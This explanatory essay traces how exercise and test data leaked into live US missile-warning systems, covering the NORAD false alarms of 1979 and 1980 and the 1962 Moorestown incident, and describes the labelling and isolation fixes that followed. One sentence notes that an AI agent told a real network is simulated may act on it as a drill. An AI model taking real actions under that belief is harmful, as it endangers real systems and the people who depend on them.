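# Keeping exercises and real operations apart in military warning and decision systems

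## What can be confused, and why exercises use live systems at all

Armed forces rehearse for war with the computers, communication lines and crews they would use to fight one. Some exercises move real ships and aircraft. Others are command post exercises, in which staff sit at their usual desks and respond to invented reports. In both kinds, people handle simulated events, often in the same rooms and on the same screens they use to watch for real ones.

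Three sorts of data pass through these systems. Live data come from sensors or people reporting what is happening now. Exercise data are invented events that trainers feed to people or machines for practice. Test data are also invented, but engineers use them to check that a system's hardware or software works. One practical way to tell them apart is by who should act on a message. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a civil standard for the format of public warnings, requires every message to carry a status code that shows who should act on it. All intended recipients may act on a message coded "Actual", only designated participants may act on one coded "Exercise", and everyone should disregard one coded "Test".

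The line between training and testing can be unclear in military practice, because trainers and engineers can use the same script. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on American warning screens. Press reports blamed an exercise tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, traces the alarm to software for testing the computers.

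Two errors can follow. The first, *exercise read as real*, is treating exercise or test data, or a rival's exercise, as an actual attack. In mid-March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its troops. For one of them the American system computed an alarming "threat fan". *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, explains this term as the range of impact points that a missile's flight path leaves possible. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memorandum to the president's national security adviser, reported that the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Senior officers held an emergency call before closing the matter. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, and the Americans had to establish where they were going.

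*Real read as exercise* means treating an actual event or target as part of a drill or simulation. On 11 September 2001, the military sector that guarded the airspace over the north-eastern United States was in the middle of an annual exercise, Vigilant Guardian, when civilian controllers in Boston telephoned about a hijacked airliner. Jeremy Powell, who took the call, first asked whether this was "real world or exercise". According to oredigger61's *9-11*, a series of blog posts by a former member of the 9/11 Commission's staff, Boston's answer settled the doubt in seconds, so the error did not occur. An AI agent (an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands on a network) can make the same error if someone has told it that a real network is simulated.

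Guarding against overreaction to false alarms can make people more likely to dismiss a real warning. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum written after three false warnings in two weeks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. A crew that has learned to expect drills and glitches will rarely overreact to one, but may respond slowly to a real attack.

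### How a missile warning travelled in 1980

The American missile warning system of about 1980 is unusually well documented because Congress investigated its failures. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee, starting with the sensors.

The first warning came from satellites, whose infrared detectors picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The system then compared the heat signature with those of Soviet missiles observed earlier. Other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Designers could not solve this by lowering the sensitivity, because a system that filtered out every doubtful signal would eventually miss a missile.

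Radars would give the next warning. Pave Paws would detect missiles launched from submarines off the east and west coasts within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars facing the northern approaches, would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and another radar, PARCS, would detect them near the end of their flight. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. The National Security Archive puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from the satellites and about 15 from BMEWS.

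The data then went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in NORAD's computer system, the 427M. One segment of the system received, formatted and routed messages, a second processed and displayed the warnings, and a third kept track of satellites. The message segment had two computers; one handled live data while the other ran as a backup.

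Four command posts looked at the results: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of submarine launches, so a duty officer at SAC could compare two separate computations of a submarine-launched attack. Every other sensor, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD's computers and the communication lines out of the mountain for the radar picture of an intercontinental attack.

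NORAD checked those lines by continuously sending test messages down them. Until the false alarms of June 1980, these messages had the same format as a report of a real attack and differed only in having zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

### The three conferences

Duty officers routinely sorted out false indications during their shifts. When a sensor reported a threat, or anything ambiguous, the posts began a formal series of telephone conferences. The lowest level was the missile display conference, among duty officers. According to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon centre opened the call while NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites, and the director then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences of this kind in 1979 and 78 more to evaluate a possible threat. In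 the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine ones, about twelve a day, and 69 for possible threats.

If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, the next level was the threat assessment conference. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to work out the nature of the threat and order first steps to help the forces survive it. Hart and Goldwater list four such conferences in 1979 and 1980, two of which began with somebody practising or testing. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a decaying rocket body as a launch, and that November simulated data entered NORAD's computers. The Soviet training launches followed in March 1980, and a bad chip in a communications computer caused the alarm of 3 June.

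The highest level, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. When the senators reported in October 1980, nobody had ever convened one. The names have since changed. A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, refers to National Event and National Threat conferences.

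### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard in this chain was dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor, detecting different physical effects, must confirm an attack. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, and a radar detects radio waves reflected off the missile. Glare that causes a false infrared detection is unlikely to also produce a radar signal in the right place a few minutes later. Hart and Goldwater called the arrangement "fundamental and critical". Hayes reports that in the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command still rates its warning coverage by the system's ability to detect launches in both ways.

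The rule that two sensors must agree can catch a sensor's mistake, but it is less useful for keeping exercises apart from real operations. Exercise or test data can enter at the computers that combine the sensors' reports, and a competent script for a simulated attack will include both the satellite detection and the radar track in the proper order. Agreement between the two is then no help unless the officer can check the sensors' own readings. Officers could do this in June 1980, because the command posts' display boards showed the sensors' own indications beside the computer's output. According to Brown's memorandum, duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because those indications were absent. The rule also cannot expose a rival's exercise. If both a satellite and a radar had tracked the Kuril missiles, both would have correctly shown missiles in flight.

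Using the second sensor also takes time, which commanders who face short-range missiles have decided they do not always have. The 2011 instruction describes a policy of "assured" warning in regional theatres, under which crews send reports as fast as they can and accept that more of them will be false. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. Hayes finds it striking how often the word "unambiguous" appears, given that real information is seldom unambiguous.

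### What the machine may do unasked

NORAD's computers were part of a decision support system, which is software that gathers, sorts and displays information, or recommends actions, for a commander who decides. The damage a stray exercise message can do depends on how much such a system does before a person steps in. Five stages are worth distinguishing.

- **Sorting.** The machine decides what deserves attention, as when it matched infrared signatures against those of known missiles. An error here may cost a duty officer some minutes, or may hide a real launch.
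- **Displaying.** The machine puts the result in front of people. NORAD's output appeared automatically at the other command posts, and before June 1980 NORAD's own staff had no display of what they were sending.
- **Alerting.** The machine demands attention. After the June alarms NORAD fitted monitors that sounded an alarm for its operators whenever an active missile warning message went out.
- **Recommending.** The machine proposes what to do. In 1980 the controllers had checklists for this.
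- **Executing.** The machine acts. OASIS sketches a beach with tsunami sirens, each of which goes off when its own readings and those of its neighbours indicate a wave, with no human in between.

Even in the American system, where, as Hart and Goldwater rightly stressed, only trained people could direct an action, a standing order could leave a person very little to decide. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on *any* indication of attack. Brown confirmed that SAC did so even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because aircraft caught on the ground would be lost. In effect, crews started their engines because of a number on a screen. After June 1980, SAC told the officer to first compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions.

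A human at a display can notice that something looks wrong, but a siren can act on the word "Exercise" only if its designers gave it a field to read and a rule for what to do when the field is missing. The further along these five stages a machine may go alone, the more the separation has to depend on the data and the wiring rather than on anyone's judgement.

### Realism and its price

A more realistic exercise teaches more, but it also does more harm when it leaks into real operations.

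An exercise mistaken for a real attack could be harder to dismiss than the false alarms of June 1980, in which the data were poor. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had dismissed those warnings within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a missile attack would follow, and different posts were seeing different things. A good exercise script has a plausible sequence of launches, since crews would learn little from random digits. It also gives every post the same scenario, since the posts are there to practise working together. If the trainers simulate the sensor feeds as well, none of the three clues remains.

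Trainers can reduce the conflict by labelling an exercise without making it less lifelike. Under the 2011 instruction, a crew reporting a launch by voice uses the same words in a drill as in war, preceded by "exercise, exercise, exercise" when required. People can learn a great deal from an event they know is invented. But a spoken label protects only those who hear it, and it doesn't mark a track on a screen that somebody else is watching.

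Although separate equipment would be safer, armed forces often practise on their live systems, partly because crews need to know their own consoles. The air defence sector that took Boston's call in 2001 "trained as it expected to fight", according to a post by oredigger61. In its exercises, controllers in a simulation cell played outside bodies such as the civil aviation authority, and simulated radar tracks could appear on the working scopes. The crews had "sim switches" because they used the same scopes for exercises and real operations. At about 9:30 on the morning of the attacks, while the trackers were searching for a hijacked aircraft, the simulated feed came on. An officer ordered the crews to turn off the switches, and the tapes indicate that they had the order within ten seconds. The post concludes that the exercise did not interfere with the defence that day.

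Another reason to use live systems is that some faults show up only in the complete, working system. NORAD sent its line checks over the circuits that would carry a real warning because it needed to know whether those circuits worked. Testing a perfect copy of the computers in another building would not have detected a broken line between Colorado and the Pentagon.

Money is another reason for using live systems. Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD tested software on the live 427M system. That system was years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget, and it had so little capacity that NORAD had put off 49 missile warning requirements. After the alarm, NORAD spent $16 million on a functionally equivalent system outside Cheyenne Mountain. GAO judged that this type of false alert should not recur once engineers could run their tests elsewhere. But the new facility was for developing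 and testing software, and NORAD still had to train crews and check its lines to the other command posts.

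## When test data reached live warning screens: 1962, 1979 and 1980

An alarm on 9 November 1979 ended software testing on NORAD's live computers. *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) contains the account that went to President Carter. It consists of a top secret memorandum by Harold Brown, the defense secretary, with covering notes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and his military assistant, Colonel William Odom.

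### Six minutes on 9 November

A test attack scenario got into the missile warning display at NORAD's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. The National Security Archive, in a headline to a later collection of documents, gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles, which may include land-based ones. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do.

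NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was invented, so they started the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations opened a threat assessment conference.

Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon, who also had direct feeds from some of the sensors, had noticed evidence that did not fit a mass attack. The infrared satellites and their transmission links were working normally but showed none of the launches on the NORAD display. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles. After about a minute, people at NORAD began to notice the inconsistencies too. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset.

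Ten interceptors, the fighters that would meet incoming bombers, still took off after NORAD alerted them, according to the National Security Archive. So did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct forces in a nuclear war. It left Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, without the president or the defense secretary on board. Brown did not record these aircraft's exact takeoff times, but he listed their launch among the errors that needed correcting.

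Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference concluded that the threat was spurious.

Six minutes was a long time to assess a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast, even if it was quick for a group of officers conferring by telephone. Five weeks earlier, at four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon had put Odom on a conference about a single missile that a west coast radar had apparently detected off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. If a real attack in November had left as little time, the first warheads might have landed before the conference reached its verdict. The doubts raised in the first minute therefore mattered more than the formal finding in the sixth, and Brown credited those early doubts with preventing a hasty reaction with nuclear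 forces.

Those doubts depended on where the test data had entered the system. The scenario appeared on NORAD's display but not on the sensors' direct lines to the other posts, so officers there could compare the two.

### The wrong tape

Most retellings give a simple cause. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, blamed "military exercise tapes" in his memoirs. On the fortieth anniversary, UPI (2019) described a missile launch drill that NORAD's systems had registered as an attack. The story goes back to Pentagon briefings in November 1979, which told reporters that a NORAD staff member had loaded the wrong tape.

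The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a cable for briefing the NATO allies, describes a portion of a recorded test scenario that went outside NORAD headquarters by mistake. The recording held test data, not exercise data, and the records do not show that it reached the live display because someone picked up the wrong reel.

NORAD spent four months trying to find the cause. It set up a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, and the board ran its last test on 14 February 1980. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that the board could not replicate the precise way a piece of equipment called the Message Generator Recorder had failed (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

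The right fix depends on the cause. If a technician loaded the wrong reel, clearer labels and a second person to check them would do much to prevent a repeat. If test data can reach a live display by a route that four months of testing cannot reproduce, it is safer to disconnect the test system from the live one. NORAD officers told Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but could not get the money.

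Brown's first remedy was a rule about giving notice. He told Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. The rule still allowed the connection to be made. Within four months, test data had twice gone out as live data.

### Did the bombers and missiles go on alert?

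Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any American nuclear force. The State Department told the allies the same, adding that the few air defence aircraft that took off had carried no nuclear weapons and were recalled within minutes. Later writers disagree with this official account. Wright says that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

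Brown's memorandum is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks, for a president who could have asked others what had happened, and was frank about the aircraft that should have stayed on the ground. But he also had reasons to reassure. The memorandum lists points to stress to Congress, the press and the allies, and the first is that the strategic nuclear forces were never activated.

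The cable to NATO adds little independent support. Defense officials cleared it, and its drafters feared that Moscow would use the alarm to weaken allied backing for new nuclear missiles in Europe, which NATO was to decide on in December. The cable also mistakenly attributes the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied these alarms, found that no such alert had occurred.

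Two points count against Brown's denial. If the standing order under which SAC alerted its bomber crews in June 1980 already applied in November 1979, it is hard to see why the crews would have stayed in their quarters. The National Security Archive also says that SAC took the "same precautionary measures" in June, which may mean that it had taken them in November too. But bomber crews certainly started their engines in June 1980, and later writers may have wrongly placed that detail in November. On present evidence Brown's denial should stand, though he was the official responsible for the forces in question.

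### Six minutes or eight

A smaller disagreement concerns timing. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data reached the operational side of the computer system for three minutes, and eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. Brown put that interval at less than six minutes.

Both figures may be right, because Brown and the Foundation seem to have counted to different events. Brown counted to when the people on the conference had recognised the threat as spurious. The Foundation counted to NORAD's formal assessment, in which the commander states how confident he is that an attack is taking place. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that the commander's assessed confidence had been "no" every time. In November 1979 the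 officers on the line may have recognised the false alarm a couple of minutes before the commander gave his assessment.

### Brzezinski's three o'clock call

The best-known scene comes from Gates's memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes, and waited for confirmation. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

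Gates's explanation that exercise tapes were the cause suggests the call came on 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in its 2012 collection. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The call to Brzezinski fits the June 1980 alarm better than the November 1979 one. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the June alarm at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and Odom later said that he had monitored that night's conference. The faulty chip in June put the digit 2 in place of zeros in the missile count, so it would have produced numbers like 2,200. Brown's account of the November alarm does not mention a call to Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a real night-time call to Odom in the autumn of 1979 about the supposed missile off Oregon, and someone could easily have confused that call with the others later.

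None of this proves when the call took place. Gates was retelling in 1996 what Brzezinski had told him, and he may have combined an hour and a number from June with a cause from November. The date affects how serious the November alarm was. If the call came in November, a test scenario came within a minute of reaching the president as news of an all-out attack. If it came in June, the only people known to have dealt with the November alarm as it unfolded are the officers at the command posts and on the conference.

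### Brezhnev's complaint

American newspapers had reported that the military did not tell the country's leaders about the alarm, which was one of the things that disturbed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought a message for Carter to the State Department. Some later records date the visit to 14 November, but Vance's *Memorandum for the President* (1979), sent to Carter on the evening of the 13th, reported that it had taken place that day.

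Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and asked what kind of mechanism made such an incident possible. He warned that the world could find itself on the edge of a precipice without the president knowing. He said such errors had to be excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He did not accept a computer fault as a full explanation, because people had made the decisions that followed.

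Carter's advisers disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. The Soviet news agency TASS soon published a similar commentary, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, took this as proof that the message was the start of a propaganda campaign aimed at the coming NATO decision. He wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the secretary of state's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to strain relations with another protest. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside Shulman's argument.

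In a State Department memorandum of 16 November 1979, Shulman wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by how complacently people handled them. He asked whether Washington would not be concerned to learn that a similar Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. He also noticed that the emergency procedure did not provide for telling the secretary of state about an all-out attack.

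The sharper line prevailed, and on 4 December an American official handed the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviets answered that they had not been looking for a quarrel and that their concern was "profound and natural".

Odom was probably right that Moscow saw a use for the incident, but Moscow could also have feared the danger it was exploiting. The American reply did not answer Brezhnev's question about the mechanism, and no reply could have answered it fully, because NORAD's review board was still running tests in December 1979 to find out what had gone wrong.

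### 5 and 6 March 1980

While Hartinger's report on the November incident awaited his signature, test data went out as live data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memoranda about these events, both dated 7 March. One is a Joint Staff draft, and the other is by William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering.

On 5 March, engineers were checking Pave Paws West, a new radar in California that was not yet in service, while a NORAD general monitored the work. Two simulations ran without trouble. Shortly after a third started, the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and reported it to NORAD as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference about a minute later.

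Matching of this kind is an ordinary part of tracking, since a radar computer must constantly determine whether a new detection belongs to an object it is already tracking. In this case the match caused the system to treat a simulated missile as real, although nobody had loaded the wrong tape or pressed the wrong button. According to Perry, NORAD recognised the error immediately. The contractor was to change the software.

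The test on 6 March was larger. It linked NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre with one of the infrared warning satellites and its ground station in Australia, and was to last six hours. The staff draft lists the precautions: all participants and users had received 72 hours' notice, and in NORAD's command centre, "test override" lights were on and an open voice line connected everyone using the data.

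Two hours into the test, the ground station received an instruction to throw a switch. The switch ended up in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference four minutes after the instruction. The two memoranda differ on who made the mistake. According to the staff draft, the operator in Australia set the switch wrongly. In Perry's version, he followed a wrong order from someone at Buckley, in Colorado. According to both, no military forces reacted on either day.

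The details of the precautions come only from the staff draft. Perry does not mention the 72 hours, the lights or the voice line. A cover sheet advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to shelve the draft because it was poorly written and added nothing to Perry's report. The draft did add those details, but the criticism is still a reason to treat the list with some care.

The outcome reassured Perry. He believed that the test procedures ruled out a false alert and that new software and better procedures would correct the two errors. But he sent Gerald Dinneen, the assistant secretary responsible for command and control, to NORAD at once to look for further corrections.

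### Did the warning lights make the difference?

The precautions may explain why 6 March turned out differently from 9 November. In November the test data surprised the command posts, and ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off. No aircraft took off in March, when everyone knew that a test was under way. According to the staff draft, everyone concerned knew about the problem immediately because of the precautions. That is plausible, since an officer with an open line to the people running a test can ask them about it.

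But the two events differed in too many other ways to serve as a controlled comparison. The November scenario showed hundreds of missiles, whereas neither memorandum gives the size of the simulated attack on 6 March. The November data appeared on NORAD's own display and spread automatically from there, while the March data came from a single ground station during a test that a general was watching. The Pentagon had also been revising its procedures for launching fighters and command aircraft since November, so the aircraft might have stayed on the ground in March even without the lights or voice line. Officers who remembered November also had good reason to be suspicious of a sudden attack on the screen.

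The 5 March test complicates the comparison further. The draft records no 72-hour notice, lights or voice line for it, yet no forces reacted then either. The officers had another reason to discount the report, because the radar was not in service.

NORAD would have had to send the same scenario by the same route to crews who were expecting it and crews who were not to isolate the effect of notice, and nobody would want to do that on a live warning system. The March record does show that the precautions affected how people responded after the data had escaped, but neither the notice nor the lights could prevent a switch from being in the wrong position.

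Advance notice of a test also makes it easier to mistake a real event for part of the test. For six hours on 6 March, everyone on the voice line could have assumed that any missile that appeared was test data.

On 14 March, eight days after the switch error, Hartinger sent his letter about the November alarm. He wrote that, whatever the cause had been, stringent safeguards now precluded a repetition. He could not have known this. His board had been unable to reproduce the failure, so he could not test whether the new safeguards would have stopped it.

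### Moorestown, 28 October 1962

Brown and Sagan drew opposite lessons from the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Brown told Carter that the November incident had considerably reassured him, because the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), objected that the outcome had depended on circumstances, and that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if the alarm had come during a political crisis. He thought officials who blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape were avoiding the question of how they had designed the system.

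Sagan's book also describes an earlier case, during the Cuban missile crisis, in which test data did coincide with a real object. In October 1962 the Air Force had turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to watch for missile launches. Shortly before 9 a.m. on the 28th, its operators telephoned NORAD to report that a missile was on its way from Cuba. They expected it to land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

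After nothing exploded at 9:02, the operators worked out what had happened. Moorestown had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Much the same error occurred in 1980, when the Pave Paws computer matched a simulated target to a real one.

Other radars covering part of the same area might have exposed the error at Moorestown that morning, but they were not operating. Notice that a satellite was due to pass could also have exposed it, but the unit that normally sent the operators those notices had taken on other work because of the crisis.

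In November 1979 officers could compare NORAD's display with the sensors' own reports within a minute. In 1962 the deciding evidence was that nothing had hit Florida. Waiting to see whether a warhead arrives can work for one missile, but it would not have worked for the 200 on NORAD's display in 1979.

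## Separating exercise data and marking them

Engineers can keep invented data separate from real warnings in three ways. They can run tests and exercises on a second copy of the system, use the live system but give the invented data its own channel, or send everything down the same channel and label each message. A second copy is the safest because test data cannot reach a commander's screen if the copy has no connection to it. Labeling is the weakest because it works only if every program along the way reads the label and passes it on. A large warning system is likely to need all three, since the safer arrangements leave more of the real system untested.

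### The test centre outside the mountain

After test data reached its live screens in November 1979, NORAD paid for an off-site test facility. Hart and Goldwater describe it as a complete computer centre, physically and electrically separated from Cheyenne Mountain. Physical separation makes it hard for someone to load a test tape on the wrong machine, while electrical separation guards against test data passing electronically into the live system. Both protections were useful because the cause of the November alarm was still unknown.

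Once senior officials wanted the centre, the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The centre began limited work on 29 September 1980. According to GAO, NORAD leased the computers from Honeywell and bought some equipment from Ford Aerospace. Engineers could now stress-test new software, loading it until it failed, without using the computers that provided missile warning.

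A functionally equivalent copy can still differ from the live system. In 1980 Air Force technicians checked more than 400 circuits in the live system, with over 3,000 wires, and corrected errors in the wiring and the documentation. Until then the system had not matched its drawings, so a copy built from them might have behaved differently. A copy also has its own components, so when a part fails in the live system, the copy keeps working and engineers have to look for the fault in the original.

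The copy also stops matching the original whenever someone changes only one of them. NORAD was about to put larger computers into its message segment and planned to replace the whole system by 1988, so it would have to keep updating the copy. New software must also eventually be installed in the mountain, and any test setting or scenario file that its developers forgot to remove will be installed with it.

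### Simulated tracks on working consoles

A copy is of little use to crews who need to practise with real aircraft and real radars. Trainers therefore mix "live", "virtual" and "constructive" players on one screen. A live player is a real crew in a real aircraft, a virtual player is a real crew in a simulator, and a constructive player is a computer-generated aircraft and crew. This lets a fighter controller practise against forty attackers when only four aircraft are in the air.

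Missile defence crews have another reason to mix real and simulated tracks. They cannot all leave their posts to train, and no one will build a second set of radars for training. The US Missile Defense Agency calls the ability to keep a network on watch while some of its users train or run tests on it "concurrent test, training and operations". The same machines then hold both real and simulated tracks, and the simulated ones must never reach a launcher.

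The protection a separate channel gives depends on where the simulated tracks enter the system. Trainers can feed them in at the sensor, as the engineers did with the California radar in March 1980. This tests nearly everything, but the simulated tracks may then reach every computer and command post beyond the sensor. Trainers can also feed them in at the last step, the operator's display. Few people outside the exercise can then see them, but the exercise does not test the links or the computers that combine the sensors' reports. The "sim switches" that air defence crews used in 2001 could work only if the display could still separate the simulator's tracks from the others.

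Designers also have to control what data leaves the console. A simulated bomber on one controller's scope does little harm until the console forwards it to a ship or another headquarters, as consoles on a shared network routinely do. A one-way connection into the training display would prevent this, but it would also stop the controller from practising with anyone else over the network, which is often the purpose of the exercise.

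A third weak point is the tracking software. If real and simulated detections go into one pool, the software can join them into a single track, as it did in March 1980. A rule that bars the software from ever matching a simulated detection with a real one, however close together they are, would prevent this. The rule requires a label on every detection, so even a well-designed separate channel depends partly on labels.

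### June 1980: an idle line that looked like an attack

NORAD had to check its lines to the other command posts over the same circuits that would carry a real warning, so it could not use a copy or a separate channel. The check messages differed from attack warnings only in having zeros in place of the number of missiles.

A small computer called a multiplexer put NORAD's results into messages and sent them continuously to the other American posts and to Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. It could not mark a message as a line check. Receiving computers treated each message as a report on an attack, which normally showed no missiles.

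The fault first appeared on 28 May. For six seconds, the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles that the northern radar chain had supposedly detected. Nobody acted on the display because it was so brief, but NORAD began a technical investigation. In a Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, Harold Brown traced this incident and the two that followed to the same component.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, to 200 according to Brown. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of a launch. NORAD's screen received its data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, so the false numbers never appeared there.

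Within two minutes of the first false number, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Six minutes into the incident, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles as detected by the northern radars. Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's screen, which had shown nothing until then, began to show 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly already landed.

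The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did this to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the higher conference automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

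Every missile count that Brown gives for SAC's display in the three incidents contains only twos and zeros: 2,020 in the first; 2, 200 and 2,020 in the second; and 2,000 in the third. The faulty chip replaced zeros with twos in random fields and at random command posts, which is why the posts' displays differed.

Investigators identified the chip as a 74175, a common part that stores four bits. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010. If NORAD's equipment used such a code, a single wrong bit was enough to turn "no missiles" into "two missiles", or into "two thousand" if the error fell in the thousands digit. Four separate laboratory or engineering teams examined the tarnish on the chip's pins, and all concluded that it had not caused the failure.

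### The second alarm and the repairs

Brown told Carter that the error had recurred on 6 June despite a change to the software. Hart and Goldwater add that NORAD engineers were running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. They reproduced it at 3:38 p.m., while the lines to the other command posts were still connected.

SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and false numbers appeared seconds later at the Pentagon and its alternate command post. The bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD said immediately that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. More false launches appeared while the engineers were still searching for the cause.

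The engineers had relied on an automatic interrupt, which NORAD installed after 3 June to stop false data from going out, but it failed to do so. Nobody should have reproduced a false attack on circuits that ended at a bomber command, even though it was reasonable to look for the fault and the test centre had not yet opened. A temporary receiver at the end of each line would have shown the engineers the same wrong digits.

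NORAD then switched to its backup computer, which used completely different hardware and software. All the command posts would now receive the same information, but NORAD lost some of the displays that helped it assess an attack in detail.

The most important lasting change was to the format of the line-check message, which now reported the state of the communications system and had no field for missiles. If a chip corrupted it, the result would be a damaged status report. GAO says the commander of NORAD also had to release every outgoing warning message. This put a person between the computer and the other posts, but slowed warnings somewhat.

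NORAD also added two error checks. One was a parity check, in which the sender adds a bit so that the number of ones is always even, or always odd, which lets the receiver detect any single wrong bit. The other was a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using binary arithmetic without carries or borrows, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ.

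Such a check detects only errors introduced after the sender has calculated the check. If the multiplexer had written its twos into the message before computing the remainder, the false attack would have arrived with a valid check. NORAD therefore also wrote programs that traced each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input.

Neither kind of error check would have helped in November 1979, because a simulated attack can pass through a network without a single wrong bit. These checks show that a message arrived as the sender wrote it, but the receiver needs another way to tell whether the events in it are real.

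New message formats were also harder to introduce than new checks, because every receiver had to understand them. In October 1980 NORAD, the Joint Chiefs, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre were still studying how to restructure the warning messages. They had reason to hurry, because computers or communications equipment sent out a false piece of information perhaps two or three times a year, NORAD's spokesmen told the senators. Nobody had kept records of such events before June.

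### The fields that hold a label today

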